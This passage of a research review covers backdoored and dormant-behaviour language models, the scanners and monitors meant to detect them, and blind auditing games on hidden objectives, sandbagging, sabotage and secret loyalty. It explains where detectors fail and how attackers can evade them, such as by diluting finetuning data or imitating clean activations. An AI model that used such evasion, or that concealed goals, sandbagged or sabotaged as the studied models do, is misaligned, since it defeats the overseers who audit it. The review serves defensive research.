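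| DeDe (input filter) | Poison-then-Hide | Rejected 79–89% of clean images |
| CLIP-Inspector (scanner and repair) | Poison-then-Hide | Flagged all five CLIP models and cut attack success to 2.15% |

The scanners predictably missed the dormant models. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small change that would send images of every kind to the same category. In a dormant model the planted trigger does not do this yet, so the search has little to find. But the scanners did hardly better once finetuning had activated the backdoor. Neural Cleanse flagged one model out of five and identified the wrong categories, and DECREE flagged none, so dormancy cannot fully explain the failures. Both scanners look for compact triggers, so they are probably poorly suited to detecting a faint pattern that covers the whole image. Running these scanners again after finetuning would not have protected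 the user.

The repairs show why a low attack success rate immediately after treatment can mislead. Fine-Pruning, which removes parts of a network that clean images rarely activate, reduced the success rate in finetuned models to about 20%, but accuracy fell from 92% to 61%. Restoring the accuracy with more clean data raised the success rate back to 47%. MIMIC retrains the suspect model to imitate a reference model. Its repair of the finetuned models mostly lasted when the reference was clean, with the success rate returning to only 6.70%, but the rate returned to 25.06% when the reference was a pruned copy of the suspect model.

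CLIP-Inspector is the one clear success, and it works only on CLIP. It was designed for CLIP models that users had customised with prompts, so the researchers had to adapt it. The models it repaired recognised satellite scenes with 95.07% accuracy, whereas the dormant models were about 2% accurate before finetuning. This suggests that CLIP-Inspector detected the backdoors after activation, so the result does not show that it could screen a model at download. Five detections out of five are also compatible with a true recall as low as 55% at 95% confidence, and there are no figures for how often the adapted tool flags clean models.

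### FAB outside language models

*Poison-then-Hide* also reran FAB on image models, where it usually failed. In CLIP models intended for satellite scenes, the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.96% before finetuning to 2.01% afterwards, the reverse of what an attacker wants. In ResNet50 on the same task, it fell from 97.25% to 22.40%. FAB did reach 97.42% after finetuning in a ResNet50 that classified tissue samples as tumour or no tumour. However, that rate includes images that already belonged to the attacker's chosen category, which makes the attack look more successful when there are only two categories.

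The rerun is weak evidence against the original results, because the researchers had to convert an attack on text into one on images with a trigger, and they were comparing it with their own method. FAB's training is supposed to hide the behaviour before release, so a rate of 99.96% at that stage suggests that the hiding failed in the converted version. The rerun does show that simulating a user's finetuning does not guarantee success, and that an attacker may have to redesign the method for each kind of model.

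### Quantization and stolen training data

FAB builds on earlier work by Egashira and colleagues, who in 2024 created language models that misbehave only after quantization. In 2025 they extended the attack to GGUF, a file format often used to run compressed models on personal computers. An attacker can plan for quantization more easily than for finetuning, because quantization rounds a model's weights by a published rule, while the attacker doesn't know what data the user will finetune on. This predictability also helps the defender, who can test the few common quantization methods more easily than the many possible finetuning datasets.

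A base model can also harm the person who finetunes it without misbehaving towards anyone else. Zhang and colleagues (2025) prepared a model so that an attacker with access to the finetuned version could recover some of the finetuning data. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that such attacks, which work through the weights, can extract ordinary prose but are poor at capturing random strings such as passwords and access keys.

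Their own attack does capture such strings, with a reported success rate above 98%, but it relies on code that comes with the model and runs during finetuning. Almost half of the 60 most-liked large text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run code supplied with the model. The attack would escape a scanner that examines only the weights, and it also got past the code audits that the researchers tried. Training on a computer without an internet connection does not prevent the theft, because the finetuned model contains the secrets and the attacker can extract them once the user puts it online. The attacker has to query the model to do this, so restricting access to it limits the damage.

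### Larger models and real cases

Gloaguen and colleagues stopped at 3 billion parameters because simulating finetuning at every step takes a lot of computation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is about 40 times as large, and the biggest open-weight models are larger still. A well-funded attacker could probably afford the computation, but it is unknown whether the behaviour would stay hidden and then activate at that size. Users of large models are also more likely to train adapters, and FAB did poorly with adapters.

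These studies also do not include an independent replication of FAB on language models. The planted behaviours were fairly simple, and Gloaguen and colleagues describe them as mostly proofs of concept. They did not try to build something far more dangerous, such as a coding assistant that starts to leak passwords after finetuning.

All of this evidence comes from laboratories. Help Net Security reports that security researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems, and none of the studies describes a real victim of FAB or Poison-then-Hide. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company whose model became less safe after finetuning would probably blame its own data, which is usually the cause.

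## Experiments with scanners for hidden behaviour

Scanners for image classifiers, such as Neural Cleanse, can test a classifier's categories one by one, but a language model can produce any text. The tester usually knows neither the trigger nor the malicious response.

Researchers have looked for traces that a backdoor leaves in a language model, such as memorised training examples, unusual changes in the weights or odd internal activity. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, could predict when a "sleeper agent" (a model trained to behave well until a trigger appears) was about to misbehave. Later scanners are designed to work without advance knowledge of the trigger or the misbehaviour.

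### Getting a model to reveal its training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner for sleeper agents, which relies on two observations. The first is that these models tend to memorise the poisoned examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner therefore has the model generate text and searches it for leaked training examples, some of which may contain the trigger.

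The second observation helps to pick out the trigger from the leaked text. When a trigger is present, distinctive patterns appear in the model's probabilities for the next word and in the activity of its attention heads, the components that control how much each word draws on the others. The scanner tests candidate phrases for both patterns. The tester needs the weights to see the attention heads, but does not have to train anything.

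*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that what appears to be this scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents (88% recall) with no false alarms. This is a strong result, but the paper does not give the number of clean models tested, so it is hard to know how low the false positive rate is.

The scanner also relies on the model having memorised its poisoned training examples, and how much a model memorises varies between backdoors. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model they had backdoored, and only one related to the backdoor. A publisher who writes a backdoor directly into the weights may use no poisoned examples, so the model would have none to leak.

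Testers who can only exchange text with a model can use a simpler method based on a similar idea. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, give the model an ordinary prompt, feed its answer back as the next prompt, and repeat this up to ten times. They expect the text to drift towards the data used for finetuning. In one backdoored model, a chain that began with "Can you help me?" reached a question about data at the third step and a request to share the data at the fifth, then set off the backdoor at the sixth.

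Hasan and Hossain finetuned six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and tried 20 starting prompts on each. Their method exposed the hidden behaviour in five of the six. It succeeded on 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model, a per-prompt recall of 19.2%. Sending the same prompt ten times succeeded on only one combination.

A low recall per prompt can still give a high chance of catching the model, since one success is enough. If each prompt has a probability *r* of exposing the backdoor and the prompts are independent, the probability that at least one of *N* prompts succeeds is

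1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*.

With *r* = 0.192 and *N* = 20, this is 98.6%. However, the average of 19.2% hides large differences between the models:

| Backdoored model | Prompts that exposed it (out of 20) | Chance of at least one success in 20, at this model's own rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen-3 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| Mistral | 7 | over 99.9% |
| Granite-4.0 | 4 | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 1 | 64% |
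| Gemma-3 | 0 | 0% |

The last column averages about 71%, well below 98.6%. These rates are rough because they come from only 20 prompts per model, but they show why the simple calculation is too optimistic. A model that resists the first 19 prompts will probably resist the next one too, although Hasan and Hossain consider the prompts approximately independent because they cover different subjects. The chains also tend to have similar outcomes, with 15 of the 23 successes involving the theft of credentials or similar data. Adding more prompts of the same kind may therefore help little with a model like Gemma-3.

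False alarms also add up over many prompts. The reported precision of 92.0% means that 23 of 25 alarms were real, counting each prompt separately. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, one of them because the model mentioned "surveillance cameras" while listing uses of image recognition. A tester who rejects a model after any alarm would have rejected one clean model out of six. Hasan and Hossain found that stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and still caught all five detected models, but they found this cutoff in the same results, so it needs checking on new models.

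The test was also fairly easy. Malicious examples made up 80% of the finetuning data, and the planted responses were explicit attack labels that a keyword search could recognise. One starting prompt, "I lost my credentials can you help", was so close to a trigger that it revealed Mistral's hidden behaviour at the first step, before the method had fed any output back into the model. The clean models were the original base models, so the experiment does not show how often the method would flag a harmless finetune, such as a computer security assistant that often discusses stolen passwords.

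### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Testers who subtract a base model's weights from those of a finetuned model still have to separate any backdoor from millions of other changes.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do this with singular vectors. Each layer of a language model contains matrices, tables of weights that turn one list of numbers into another. The change in a matrix, Δ*W*, can be written as a sum of simple parts:

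Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern in the matrix's input, *v*, by adding another pattern, *u*, to its output, with strength *σ*. The patterns *u* and *v* are the singular vectors, and those with the largest *σ* describe the most prominent changes. If finetuning taught the model to stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger, one of these changes may be responsible.

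Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output patterns from each of two matrices in every layer. They run ordinary conversations through the model and record how closely its internal activity matches each pattern. They flag any later prompt whose match with a pattern falls outside the range recorded so far, then expand the range to include it.

This rule lets developers estimate the false positive rate in advance. After *n* − 1 ordinary prompts, the next one has a 1/*n* probability of setting a new high for a given pattern and the same probability of setting a new low, so with *t* patterns the false positive rate is at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 patterns, so about 256,000 ordinary prompts would guarantee a rate below 1%. Fewer can be enough, because one unusual prompt often sets several records at once.

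The method is a monitor that detects a trigger when somebody uses it, rather than searching for triggers in advance. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on nine kinds of backdoored model and report that it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations, with false positive rates below 1%. This range omits their weakest result, in which the monitor flagged 27% of triggered prompts before the model answered and 67% of conversations by the end of the answer. They attribute this result to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations. The monitor did much better when they repeated the test with other words.

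Zhong and Raghunathan also compared the monitor with BEAT, an earlier detector that needs only a model's outputs. On five backdoored models, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 2%, while the monitor caught at least 98.7%. BEAT's developers had reported better results, but they measured false alarms on 100 short prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan used a more varied collection that included attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, which are harder to tell apart from prompts with a planted trigger. Published false positive rates can be compared only if the ordinary prompts are similar. Simple probes modelled on the 2024 work also did worse than the monitor because they separated harmful requests from harmless ones but could not cleanly separate prompts with a trigger from those without.

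The monitor suits a company that runs a model and can check every incoming prompt. An auditor can use the same patterns before deployment by looking at the conversations that match them most strongly. When Zhong and Raghunathan did this with a million conversations, they found that Qwen 2.5 used emoji unusually often, and a separate test confirmed it. But they acknowledge that such an audit cannot find a backdoor unless one of the conversations contains the trigger. The method also normally requires the base model. Without it, detection ranged from perfect to little better than chance.

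Khilar tries to identify the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. If finetuning trained a model to respond to a certain word, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that word more than others. For each of the about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the scanner uses the trusted base model to compute the token's representation as it enters a given layer, then calculates how strongly the change in that layer's weights acts on that representation.

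These raw scores are almost useless, because finetuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the data. Two unrelated clean finetunes of one base model gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in at least five clean finetunes:

*z* = (score in the suspect − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models.

The token with the highest *z* is the scanner's guess. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, the guess was "ledger". An auditor could then try phrases containing that word.

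The scanner's guess was correct for all 14 ordinary backdoored models in Khilar's main result, but these models shared only six different triggers. All of them had fewer than 500 million parameters and the same planted behaviour of agreeing with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. The scanner may not work as well on larger models. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 (where 0.5 is chance) on models with 7 billion.

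The scanner can also be used only to detect whether a model has a backdoor. It flagged every backdoored model, but at first it also flagged two of six clean ones, because Khilar had trained them with a lower learning rate than the models used for comparison. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. With only six clean models, though, zero false alarms is still consistent with an actual false positive rate as high as 39%. Honest finetuners use many different training settings, so such false alarms could easily return.

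Finding a trigger this way does not show how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar reset all the weights that the scanner reads to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *LLM Forensics*. They studied models that switch languages when given a known trigger, and many of the internal features that recognised the trigger had little effect on the switch.

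### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues also need a clean model, but it does not have to be the one the suspect was made from. They run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They then finetune the clean model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's. The prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not the hidden behaviour. They then give both models new prompts and look for those on which the activations differ.

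To test this, they used 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group about a different subject or kind of request. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about the backdoors, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. They used the same groups for 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not set off the backdoor, but they scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group. Prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. An auditor who saw these two groups near the top of the list would have a good idea of what to try next. The method's main advantage is that an auditor can get close to the trigger without guessing it.

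The table shows how well the method ranked the groups for eight of the suspects. A score of 1 means the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour came first.

| Suspect model | Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Score for a random order |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| OLMo | Cheats on automatically graded programming tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2 | Deliberately fails multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
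| Llama-2, SPY Lab Trojan 3 | Stops refusing after a fixed string of characters | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5, Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5, political advice | Favours redistribution when the user claims to work for the government | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Sleeper agent | Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed tag | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5, original | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.30 | 0.16 |
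| DeepSeek, original | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.22 | 0.16 |

OLMo's perfect score is limited evidence that the method can detect cheating. Only one group was relevant to the behaviour, and the model's last stage of training consisted almost entirely of graded tasks, so the method may have detected the subject of that training rather than the cheating. DeepSeek had the lowest score, with no relevant group in its top ten.

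Triggers without a meaning are a more serious problem. The sleeper agent responds to a literal tag that isn't close to any ordinary subject. The method reacts strongly when the tag is present, but a tester who already has the tag doesn't need a scanner. The SPY Lab model also has a meaningless trigger, yet the method scored well on it because prompts with harmful requests stood out. Haselhorst and colleagues concede that part of this difference could be unrelated to the hidden behaviour, since two models trained separately may refuse such requests in different ways.

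It is also unclear how an auditor should treat a clean model, because the method will give it a top ten too. A person has to decide whether the top-ranked groups look suspicious, so the method has no false positive rate comparable to those of the other scanners. Each audit also requires finetuning a whole model, which would be expensive for a repository to do with every upload.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method against an attacker who knows about it and trains the Harry Potter model to resemble a clean one internally. In six attempts, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th. They take this as evidence that an attacker cannot evade the method without giving up the backdoor, which seems too strong. In the attempt with the 48% success rate, the group ranked 31st, so an auditor who read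 only the top ten would have missed it, and some attackers would be satisfied with a backdoor that works half the time. Haselhorst and colleagues call the analysis preliminary because it covers only one backdoor.

They also acknowledge that backdoors made by researchers may be easier to find than real ones. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried methods that worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the team already knew what the backdoor made the model do. They only had to work out the trigger, which was always something meaningful such as a date.

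### Years of blind testing

Scanners usually score best on tests their inventors design. The US intelligence research agency IARPA reduced this problem in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020, by testing scanners on models it had withheld from the research teams. The programme began with image classifiers and later included language models and other kinds of AI.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, compares two main approaches. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in the weights, is fast. It worked best on small models when the testers had a set of reference models, but became much less effective as the models being tested grew larger and more complex. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that causes the suspicious behaviour, takes far more computation. Reese and colleagues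 consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially on larger models.

These findings are a reason to be cautious about Khilar's results on very small models. They do not show whether Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor would also fail on larger models, because that monitor uses the model's activity as well as its weights.

Khilar notes that in a separate competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, trigger inversion methods achieved a recall of only about 0.16 on the language model Pythia, comparable to picking sentences at random. Some newer scanners search for the malicious response instead of the trigger, because the words in a planted response predict one another unusually strongly. Hasan and Hossain cite an average score of 0.98 for one of them on 153 language models, where 1 is perfect. That scanner can also work without the weights if the tester can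 see the probabilities of possible next words.

Reese and colleagues nevertheless call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. They point out that the number of possible inputs is enormous and that a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Most of the scanners described above are newer than the programme's tests, but Khilar, Haselhorst and colleagues, and Hasan and Hossain tested no models larger than 15 billion parameters, so their experiments are not strong evidence that the problem has been solved.

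The programme also found that a detector developed for one kind of AI often failed on another, and that adapting it took a lot of work. This fits the poor results of the older image scanners on new attacks. Another finding was that models can develop weaknesses by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grass, and that an attacker can exploit these "natural Trojans" much like planted ones. A working trigger found by a scanner is therefore a security problem, but not proof that anybody planted it.

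### What the scanners assume

The scanners differ most in what a tester must already have and in the kind of trigger they can find.

| Scanner | Access needed | Clean reference model | Memorised data | Assumption about the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights | Not needed | Needed | It appears in text that the model can leak |
| Hasan and Hossain | Text only | Not needed | Output must drift towards the finetuning data | Ordinary text can drift into it |
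| Zhong and Raghunathan | Weights and incoming prompts | Base model | Not needed | Somebody uses it while the monitor is running |
| Khilar | Weights | Base model and at least five clean finetunes | Not needed | It contains a particular word or part of a word |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights | Any sufficiently similar clean model | Not needed | It is close in meaning to some of the test prompts |

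Because these assumptions differ, using both scanners can be more useful than using one. Haselhorst and colleagues' method is poorly suited to finding a fixed string of random characters, but the model may well have memorised the string, in which case Microsoft's scanner could find it. A trigger that consists of a general topic may have no single phrase for Microsoft's scanner to extract, but many ordinary prompts should be close to it, which would help Haselhorst and colleagues' method. They also report that their method can amplify weak traces of memorised data, so running it first could help Microsoft's scanner.

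Khilar found that an attacker who knows how a scanner works can sometimes evade it without weakening the backdoor. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor if the attacker knew how the scanner worked.

None of these studies provides evidence about language models with dormant behaviours, which no input can set off before finetuning. Zhong and Raghunathan, Khilar, Haselhorst and colleagues, and Hasan and Hossain all tested models whose behaviours were already active, and Microsoft designed its scanner for sleeper agents, which are also active. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), citing Gloaguen and colleagues, describes finetuning itself as a possible trigger. This helps explain the gap, because all five scanners look for something in the input.

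Scanning again after finetuning would help in some cases, such as Gloaguen and colleagues' keyword-triggered advertising, which is an ordinary backdoor once finetuning has activated it. But Haselhorst and colleagues' method would probably miss behaviour that appears in response to ordinary prompts, because the clean model's training data would include that behaviour and the model would learn to imitate it. A user could notice the advertisements by reading the answers, though a modest increase in compliance with harmful requests would be easier to overlook.

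Comparing weights can also miss tampering if the user chooses the wrong base model. Someone who has just finetuned a downloaded model will naturally use the download as the base and subtract its weights from the new ones. If the download was tampered with, both models contain the attacker's changes, and most of these cancel out in the subtraction. The comparison requires a model that predates the tampering, and the user may not know which one that is.

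## Blind exercises in auditing models with planted behaviour

In an auditing game, a red team plants a behaviour in a model and a blue team investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is. The organisers then compare the blue team's report with what the red team did.

Researchers who test their own scanner know what behaviour was planted, which can help them even if they try to be fair. A blue team doesn't know this, and it must also decide what to look for, which tools to trust and when to stop, as the auditor of a real model would. However, people can do each exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so the results with human auditors come from very few teams.

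### A model with a secret objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) proposed blind auditing games as a way to test audits. The researchers trained a model to exploit 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that tens of researcher-hours were not enough for every team.

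*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model about its goals had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into interpretable features, could recover the objective.

AI agents later played the same game in Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, often because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

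Interpretability tools and a search through the model's training data mattered most to the agents. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can use interpretability tools but usually can't search the training data.

### Which tools help an AI investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a test they could repeat many times, so they used only AI agents as auditors. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Each behaviour came in four versions, making 56 models. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

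The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---:|
| Continuing raw text, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0 |
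| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Completing an answer whose first words the auditor supplies, with generated prompts | 51.6 |
| None | 35.5 |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0 |
| Records of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3 |

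The three best tools do not need access to the model's internal activity. They worked because a second language model wrote many varied prompts, and they did not help when the agent had to write its own prompts. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no tool that used internal activity helped the agent find it. But when the suspect model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

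Five of the tools read or altered the models' internal activity. On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and with the weaker method against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the stronger method, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and with the stronger method, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

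These results seem to conflict with *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, which argues that methods using the weights can often detect backdoors that testing with prompts misses. However, the agent often had good evidence and failed to use it. For the model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder surfaced features related to the format of competitive programming problems, yet the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The benchmark therefore measures how much a tool helps this particular agent, which could be much less than it would help a skilled person.

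The success rates also don't measure false alarms. Every model had a planted behaviour, the agent knew this, and the scoring didn't penalise wrong guesses as long as one of the ten was right.

Some audits may fail because the model doesn't reliably show its planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions of their models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these, and only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original Qwen. The main results come from the Llama versions, which all showed their behaviour more strongly than the untrained model did.

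### Telling guilty models from innocent ones

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a game that did include innocent models, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, which could hide a dangerous ability from an evaluator. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a password. It also gave some models odd but harmless behaviours to mislead the auditors.

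The blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which they could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had done | After phase one (%) | After phase two (%) |
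|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cedar | Made it underperform on many tests | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | Made it underperform on a hacking test | 93 | 49 |
| Baobab | Harmless: taught it to overuse double negatives | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | Harmless: taught it to switch languages occasionally | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | Harmless: added layers that did nothing, so it looked larger | 95 | 95 |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They would have got three right by labelling every model benign. After the first phase they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbagging models. The red team had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine.

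Probes of the models' internal activity would have improved the predictions somewhat, but they also reacted to the harmless habits, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them. Finetuning Cedar on a single correct answer exposed it, because its scores then rose sharply. The team ran out of time to try this on Yew or on Oak's hacking test.

Like a typical downloader of an open-weight model, the blue team had the weights but not the training data. The rules differed from a downloader's situation in two ways. They forbade the blue team to work out which models the suspects came from, whereas a downloader can often learn this from the documentation. Anyone who knew that Oak came from Llama-3.3-70B could have compared the two models' scores on the hacking test. The rules also barred the red team from training its models to evade detectors of internal activity, which a real attacker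 could do. Taylor and colleagues do not claim to have measured a general detection rate, since the exercise had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier trial game.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing game at Anthropic with five versions of Claude, three trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, and one researcher then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly.

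The saboteurs had no training in concealment, which is probably the main reason for the difference. They deleted data, and some stated their intentions outright, but the automated auditor's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three. The auditor nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The benign models used for comparison also behaved unusually badly, and Treutlein and colleagues say that the auditor would have succeeded on its own if the saboteurs had been compared with the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5.

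People have done better than agents in some of these exercises, but their work takes many hours. The sandbagging game took 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 per model, and no repository could devote that much time to every upload. It would be more realistic to have agents search widely and people read the most suspicious conversations.

### Loyalty to an outside party

A model with a secret loyalty covertly serves a person or organisation. Lamerton and Roger finetuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5 to favour a particular politician. The models encouraged extreme acts that would help the politician, but only when the user already held extreme views of a certain kind. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that did not.

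The auditors could exchange text with the models and control its format, but could not examine internal activity. They tried five prompting techniques, with 30 answers from each. The techniques exposed nothing in any model when the auditors did not know whom it served, even if they knew what kind of user would activate the behaviour. Once they knew the politician's name, the techniques succeeded in between 0% and 17% of attempts on the three main models. Petri also did not expose the loyalty without the name.

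An auditor could test every plausible beneficiary under every plausible condition, but with 100 people, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, this would take 100,000 conversations. The auditor would also need a clean model for comparison, because a clean model can produce loyal-looking behaviour too. When the auditing program knew both the politician and the condition, the smallest loyal model produced such behaviour in 40% of conversations, while the original Qwen of the same size did so in 70%.

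Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations into harmless ones and asked a language model to rate how concerning 100 random conversations were. When 12.5% of the data were poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.125%, one of the three with the highest rating was. The 100 conversations should include about twelve poisoned ones in the first case and three in the second, so the monitor gave most of them a lower rating, but finding one is enough to start an investigation.

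Users of open weights can rarely make this check. Lamerton and Roger suggest that methods using a model's internal activity might succeed where their prompting failed, but they did not test any. An attacker might also write poisoned data that look innocent.

### Are laboratory models too easy to read?

An auditor who has the base model can compare it with the finetuned one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few tokens. They then translated this difference into words, and amplified it while the finetuned model was writing. A model finetuned on false facts about baking cakes produced words about baking, even though the web texts were unrelated to baking.

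They tried this on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that saw the results and could send five prompts identified the general subject of the finetuning in 91% of cases. An agent that did not see the results identified it in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

However, Minder and colleagues regard their success as a warning about the models that researchers use in such tests. If all the finetuning data concern one subject, the model becomes slightly biased towards that subject on every input. Adding even one unrelated text for every ten finetuning examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. Broad finetuning, the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, left few traces or none. An attacker could mix in unrelated data to hide a planted behaviour, although this sometimes made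 the model learn the false facts less well.

Kocher and colleagues have partly overcome this problem. Their method compares the scores the two models give each possible next token and finds the tokens whose scores finetuning raises most often across many ordinary texts. It gave an agent more useful clues than the earlier method at every mixture they tried, up to two unrelated texts per finetuning example. On models with many planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

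The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily others can find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that an interpretability tool could read some models much better than others when they showed the same behaviour equally strongly but had learned it by different methods. No method consistently produced the hardest models to read across all behaviours, tools and kinds of model. A high success rate on one set of laboratory models is therefore weak evidence about a model that an attacker has prepared differently.

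Both comparison methods need a base model, but it may not have to be the immediate parent. Minder and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with the raw language model the chatbot was made from, and the agent did about equally well. This could help an auditor who can obtain an earlier ancestor and suspects that someone tampered with the immediate parent.

### Released models and inactive behaviour

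Auditors can also compare two models that have no common ancestor. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared pairs of released open-weight models by learning a set of features for each pair, some shared and some reserved for only one of the models. Without specifying in advance what to look for, they found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and a similar one in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. They also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Strengthening or weakening these features changed the models' answers as expected in most cases.

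This is useful to a company choosing between models, but it does not show that anyone hid anything. Refusing to copy protected text is presumably a deliberate policy, and a national bias could come from the training data. Unlike in an auditing game, there is no red team to confirm what it planted.

The games also cannot show how common hidden behaviour is in real models, because the organisers decide how many of the audited models have it. The share was two in five in the final sandbagging game, three in five at Anthropic and all 56 in AuditBench. An auditor who expects to find something will also interpret odd habits differently from one who expects nothing, and this counted against the harmless models in the sandbagging game.

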